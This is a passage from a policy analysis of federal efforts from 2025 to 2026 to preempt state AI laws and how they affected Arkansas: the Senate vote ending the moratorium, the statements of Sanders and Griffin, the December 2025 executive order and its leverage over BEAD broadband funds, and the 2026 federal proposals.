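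Republicans who liked the moratorium but cared more about the bill's tax cuts also had a reason to vote to remove it. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that removing it dealt with a major objection among conservatives uneasy about voting for the whole bill. The bill passed that day by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, so losing one more Republican senator would have defeated it.

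The Senate never voted on the five-year compromise. Blackburn's amendment removed the ten-year version still in the bill, so the 99 votes do not show how many senators would have accepted a shorter moratorium with more exceptions. Jim Steyer, who heads the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, welcomed the result but noted that only hours earlier, the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

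### How Arkansas voted

Arkansas's two Republican senators, John Boozman and Tom Cotton, voted to remove the moratorium. Since Cruz did the same, their votes alone are weak evidence of what they thought of it. In the Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Applauds Removal of AI Regulatory Moratorium* (2025), Griffin thanked both "for their help" but did not say what they had done. They may have worked against the provision privately, or he may have been thanking them only for their votes.

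The state's four House members, Rick Crawford, French Hill, Steve Womack and Bruce Westerman, are also Republicans. All four had voted for the House bill on 22 May, when it contained the ban. None of them is among the five listed in the Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn’t vote for Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill,’* (2025). The bill passed by a single vote, so any one of the four could have defeated it by voting no.

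The House never voted on the moratorium separately, so those votes can't be counted as support for it. Westerman's announcement, *Westerman Votes to Put Americans First in One Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Rep. Bruce Westerman, 2025), emphasized border security, defense, energy and taxes. On 3 July all four voted for the Senate's version, which no longer contained the moratorium, according to *Arkansas Congressional GOP delegation helps pass Senate reconciliation package 218-214* (Talk Business & Politics, 2025). They were willing to pass Trump's bill with or without the moratorium. Sanders and Griffin publicly objected to the provision, but they did not have to choose between accepting it and voting against the president's tax cuts.

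### The statements of Sanders and Griffin

Sanders called the Senate's decision "a monumental win for state leaders", for Trump's bill and for the American people. She thanked Blackburn in particular. *Following Calls from Sanders, AI Regulatory Moratorium Removed*, from the Arkansas Governor's Office, added that Acts 927, 159 and 977 could now "go into effect". This exaggerated the danger the moratorium had posed to them, since only Act 159, on the commercial use of a person's likeness, was at serious risk. On X, Sanders replaced "state leaders" with "Republican Governors", which gave her own group more of the credit.

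Griffin's statement was more about enforcement. He said that states were "uniquely situated" to regulate AI, protect consumers, prosecute people who promote child sexual abuse material, and "push back against Big Tech". Patel reports in *AG Tim Griffin agrees with U.S Senate's decision* that he also told Arkansas PBS that states should be careful not to overregulate AI, which could stifle innovation. So he shared some of the sponsors' worry about bad state laws, but did not think Congress should respond with a blanket ban on enforcing state AI laws.

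### Whether the governors' letter changed votes

Blackburn gave the best evidence that the governors' letter mattered. On the Senate floor, she regretted that she and Cruz had not found a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general, as well as House members who had "expressed concern over this language". Her own governor, Bill Lee, had signed the letter. The timing also fits, since the deal collapsed three days after the governors wrote. The Associated Press's *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* listed Republican governors as part of the conservative campaign that had been eroding support for the moratorium.

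But Blackburn agreed to a five-year moratorium two days after the governors asked Congress to remove the provision altogether, which she would hardly have done if their letter had been decisive for her. Blackburn, Hawley and Paul had all opposed the provision before the letter appeared. The changes between Sunday and Monday were a new text and a day of detailed criticism of it, much of it from child-safety groups. Blackburn's explanation for leaving the deal, that the wording failed the people who most needed protection, closely matches those groups' criticism.

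Conservative activists had also spent weeks attacking the provision. Mike Davis, a critic of large technology companies, went on Steve Bannon's podcast to urge listeners to call their senators. He told the Associated Press that he had also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House AI adviser David Sacks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, thought Republican hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor".

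Axios reported that some Republican senators objected both to losing their states' AI laws and to putting popular internet grants at risk. The parliamentarian's ruling on 27 June had reduced the risk to the grants but had not ended the dispute over it.

The governors' letter probably made it easier for Republican senators to oppose the moratorium without seeming to oppose Trump, since seventeen governors had just done so. It may also have made Blackburn less comfortable with her deal. But opponents were already close to a majority when the letter arrived, and the attorneys general had been making much the same case since May. The letter was most likely a secondary cause of the moratorium's defeat. It explains very few of the 99 votes, most of which came from senators who either already opposed the moratorium or had nothing left to gain by defending it.

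## Arkansas and the federal preemption efforts since July 2025

The Senate rejected one preemption proposal in July 2025. By 17 November, according to the Center for American Progress, House Republican leaders were considering adding another to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Because Congress treats the NDAA as a bill it has to pass, members who disliked preemption would again have had to weigh it against everything else in a large package.

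Trump openly supported the plan. In a post quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), he called for "one Federal Standard" and told Congress to "put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". By 21 November Sanders had objected, writing, "Drop the preemption plan now and protect our kids and communities" (Nusca, 2025, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*). DeSantis and Hawley also criticized the plan that week.

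This was a riskier position for a Trump ally than the one she took in June. In their letter, the governors had treated the moratorium as Congress's addition to the president's bill. That was no longer possible once Trump himself had asked for preemption. The White House was also considering an executive order against state AI laws, and Sanders's sentence could apply to either plan.

Her claim about children is hard to test because the House leaders' wording never became clear. As in June, the risk to Arkansas's law on AI images of child sexual abuse would have depended on whether the text exempted criminal penalties. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", but that Republicans were "still looking at other places". The House passed the bill the following week without the preemption language.

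### Griffin's absence from the November letter

On 25 November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. They warned of scams, deepfakes and harmful interactions with AI, especially for children and older people, and asked Congress to work with the states on rules instead. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025) lists signers from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Arkansas is not among them, although Griffin had signed a similar letter in May.

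NAAG gives no reason for any state's absence, and Arkansas's absence alone is weak evidence that Griffin had changed his mind. Colorado is also missing, even though its attorney general had co-led the May letter. In *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, the law firm Cohen Seglias counts Arkansas among the non-signers that had opposed preemption separately, because Griffin had praised the Senate's vote. But his praise came in July and concerned a different bill, so it doesn't establish what he thought of the NDAA plan.

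### The December 2025 executive order

After the defeat in Congress, the White House returned to the executive order it had drafted in November, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Trump signed it on 11 December. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Arkansas's AI laws stayed in force. The order directs federal agencies to pressure states through lawsuits, regulation and funding.

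The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* quotes one suggested ground, that such laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce". Courts have long held that the Constitution limits how far a state may burden trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. But Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts", and experts questioned whether the federal government has standing to sue a state over its AI laws, as Mollenkamp reported in *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws*.

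The commerce secretary was to identify state laws that conflict with the order's policy, including laws that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

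Finally, the order directed two White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws. The bill was not to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on the state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions would protect any Arkansas laws in those areas only from the proposed bill. According to Mollenkamp, they do not limit the task force's lawsuits or the decision to withhold money.

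Even so, Arkansas's 2025 laws are poor targets for a federal challenge. Act 977, on AI images of child sexual abuse, and Act 848, on government use of AI, cover subjects that the White House had promised its bill would not preempt. Act 159, on the commercial use of a person's likeness, and Act 827, on sexual deepfakes, have no such protection where the victims are adults. A federal lawyer could describe both as restrictions on what AI produces, but would find it hard to argue that a fake nude photograph of a real person is a truthful output. Act 927 specifies who owns AI content and trained models, and none of the five acts requires developers to publish information about their models.

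A law like the failed Senate Bill 258, which would have required developers to guard against algorithmic discrimination, would be more vulnerable to challenge under the order. An opponent could argue that complying would force developers to alter a model's accurate predictions, and forced changes to truthful outputs are among the order's stated objections.

### Arkansas's $650 million

The order matters most to Arkansas because of broadband money. The state's BEAD allocation was about $1 billion. Howie, Arkansas's broadband director, reports in *Building on the Bargain* that the state secured commitments to connect all of its more than 79,000 unserved locations for just over $300 million, or roughly $3,800 each. That left about $650 million in non-deployment funds, the part of a state's allocation that remains after it pays for construction projects.

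The sum is larger than the $500 million that the final version of Cruz's moratorium offered all the states combined. In June 2025 Arkansas could have refused its share of that new money with little loss, but under the order a state could lose money that Congress had already allocated to it.

Much of the surplus comes from the Trump administration's own changes to the program. In June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, ended the program's preference for fiber-optic cable and made states take new bids in which satellite and wireless companies could compete more easily. Costs fell, leaving a surplus of about $21 billion nationally. NTIA also withdrew its approval for non-construction spending, so states needed its permission to use the savings.

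The order told the Commerce Department to issue a notice within 90 days making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". How much federal law allows is disputed. The statute behind BEAD divides the money among the states by a formula based on how many homes and businesses lack service. NTIA then reviews each state's spending plan and considers, among other things, whether "the use of funds proposed" is in the public interest and serves the purposes of the act. The administration seems to reason that AI creates demand for fast internet, so a state that burdens AI undermines the networks BEAD pays for.

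McGrail (2026) argues in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* that the statute gives NTIA no such power. McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and previously advised a deputy commerce secretary. On this reading, NTIA may reject a wasteful project, but it may not use its review to deny a state its share under the formula. If a state fails to use its money, the statute sends it to other states under the same formula. The administration's theory also has no obvious limit. Cryptocurrency needs internet connections too, so NTIA could equally punish states for regulating that.

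The BEAD statute never mentions AI, so McGrail expects two further principles to favor the states if the text is ambiguous. Courts require clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. They also require Congress to state the conditions on a grant unambiguously, so that states know what they are accepting.

The argument about the text is persuasive. If Arkansas asked to spend part of its surplus on emergency communications, one of the uses Howie proposes, NTIA could reasonably ask whether the network is needed and what it would cost, but the state's deepfake law is irrelevant to both questions.

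Getting a court to decide the point may be harder. The statute exempts NTIA's BEAD decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies and sends disputes to a single federal court in Washington, which must uphold a decision unless it involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. A state could argue that a decision beyond NTIA's powers isn't a decision under the statute, but McGrail notes that the Supreme Court has recently read that kind of argument narrowly. A claim that the condition is unconstitutionally coercive looks even weaker. The Court has struck down a threat to more than 10 percent of a state's budget, but even the most exposed states could lose only about 2 to 3 percent of one year's spending, and the loss would not recur.

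### The missing guidance

NTIA missed the March 2026 deadline. That month its chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said the agency wanted to target only a "handful" of state laws, those that directly affect "the development and success of AI", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Laws that affect AI only tangentially would not count. Donilon's description doesn't bind the agency, but if NTIA keeps to it, Arkansas's existing laws should be safe, since they mostly deal with what people do with AI and how the state uses it.

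Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA, told a House hearing on 30 June there was still "no final decision" on the notice about AI laws. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that Roth promised guidance on the remaining money "this summer". Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress had never made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI.

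The 3 September guidance covered only part of the money. NTIA opened a new round of construction grants for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, and left "other uses of BEAD funding" for later, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the agency said the next day that more guidance was not coming right away. States were still waiting for it on 30 September, and six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, had urged the Commerce Department to release it, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). Neither Arkansas senator was among the six.

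The new round could help Arkansas somewhat. It resembles the first step in Howie's plan, a "cleanup" round for homes built since NTIA finalized its maps and for places where an earlier project fell through. Neenan (2026) reported in *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* that the Commerce Department sent states lists of locations that might qualify on 6 November, starting a nine-month process. Howie would also like to pay for regional network links, mobile coverage, faster permitting, and technology for farms and factories. Most of those uses depend on guidance that states still lacked at the end of September. Up to that point, the delay had kept Arkansas from spending most of its surplus, regardless of its AI laws.

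In the essay, Howie praises NTIA's cost-cutting and asks for clear guidance, but does not mention the condition on AI laws. That is sensible for a broadband director writing to the agency that controls the money. It also shows why the condition could be effective, because a state with $650 million waiting for approval has a reason to avoid an argument with Washington over AI.

Some states acted on that reason before NTIA had named any onerous laws. In Missouri, which had $900 million at stake, legislators hesitated over a bill to ensure that a person or company would always be liable for harm caused by AI. Louisiana representatives said they had withdrawn or stopped work on four bills after Governor Jeff Landry's office told them that the White House opposed the bills, even though Landry had signed Sanders's June 2025 letter against a ban in Congress. Missouri's governor, Mike Kehoe, had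 also signed the letter.

Arkansas legislators have had fewer chances to make that choice because the legislature holds its regular sessions in odd-numbered years. The next begins in January 2027. If the money is still under threat then, anyone who revives a bill like Senate Bill 258 will probably face the same objection as Missouri's legislators.

### The federal proposals of 2026

The White House published the outline of its bill in March 2026. According to *In Summary*, a digest by the National Governors Association, the outline asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, their control over where data centers go, and their rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate the development of AI, unduly burden lawful uses of it, or penalize developers for what other people unlawfully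 do with their models.

Most of Arkansas's 2025 laws would probably survive the framework. It would preserve general child-protection laws, including those that cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and Act 977 fits that description fairly well. Act 848 governs the state's own use of AI. Act 827 punishes people who distribute deepfakes. Federal law already makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, so a company could hardly call that a lawful use. Act 159's survival is less certain because the framework suggests a federal approach to unauthorized AI replicas of people. A federal law on replicas could replace Arkansas's law or operate alongside it, depending on how Congress wrote it.

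The rule about developers would restrict Arkansas more. The state could still jail someone who used an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate. But it might not be able to penalize the company whose model produced the image, unless a court treated the penalty as part of a general child-protection law.

The framework partly addresses Sanders's June 2025 complaint that Congress would remove state protections and put nothing in their place. It recommends that Congress provide for parental controls, age checks that protect privacy, and safeguards against sexual exploitation and self-harm. For most other risks it would rely on existing regulators and industry standards, and it opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules. This might be acceptable to a governor who mainly wanted to protect children, but it would not satisfy one who wanted states to remain free to deal with unforeseen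 problems.

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, rather than the ten proposed in 2025. It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". A three-year ban that began in early 2027 would still cover two of Arkansas's regular legislative sessions.

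A few days later, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House was negotiating with senators over a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In exchange, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act (a bill on AI replicas of a person's voice and likeness) and a federal age-verification requirement. According to the report, Blackburn was leading the work on the text, and free-speech groups objected. In 2025 Blackburn had wanted Congress to pass such protections before it preempted the states, whereas this package would do both at once.

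It would also weaken the argument Sanders bases on Congress's slowness to protect children on social media, because Congress would have acted on that subject. Arkansas would still lose some of its freedom to regulate AI for three years, so the deal would appeal mainly to officials who cared more about those protections than about keeping the power to write their own.

Congress showed little sign of passing any of this before the November midterm elections. In late September, only an AI measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had contested every federal preemption move since the executive order. It maintained that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, Broadband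 Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November. In early December a federal standard was still only a possibility. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the Democrats' midterm gains could help bring one about, but did not expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws.
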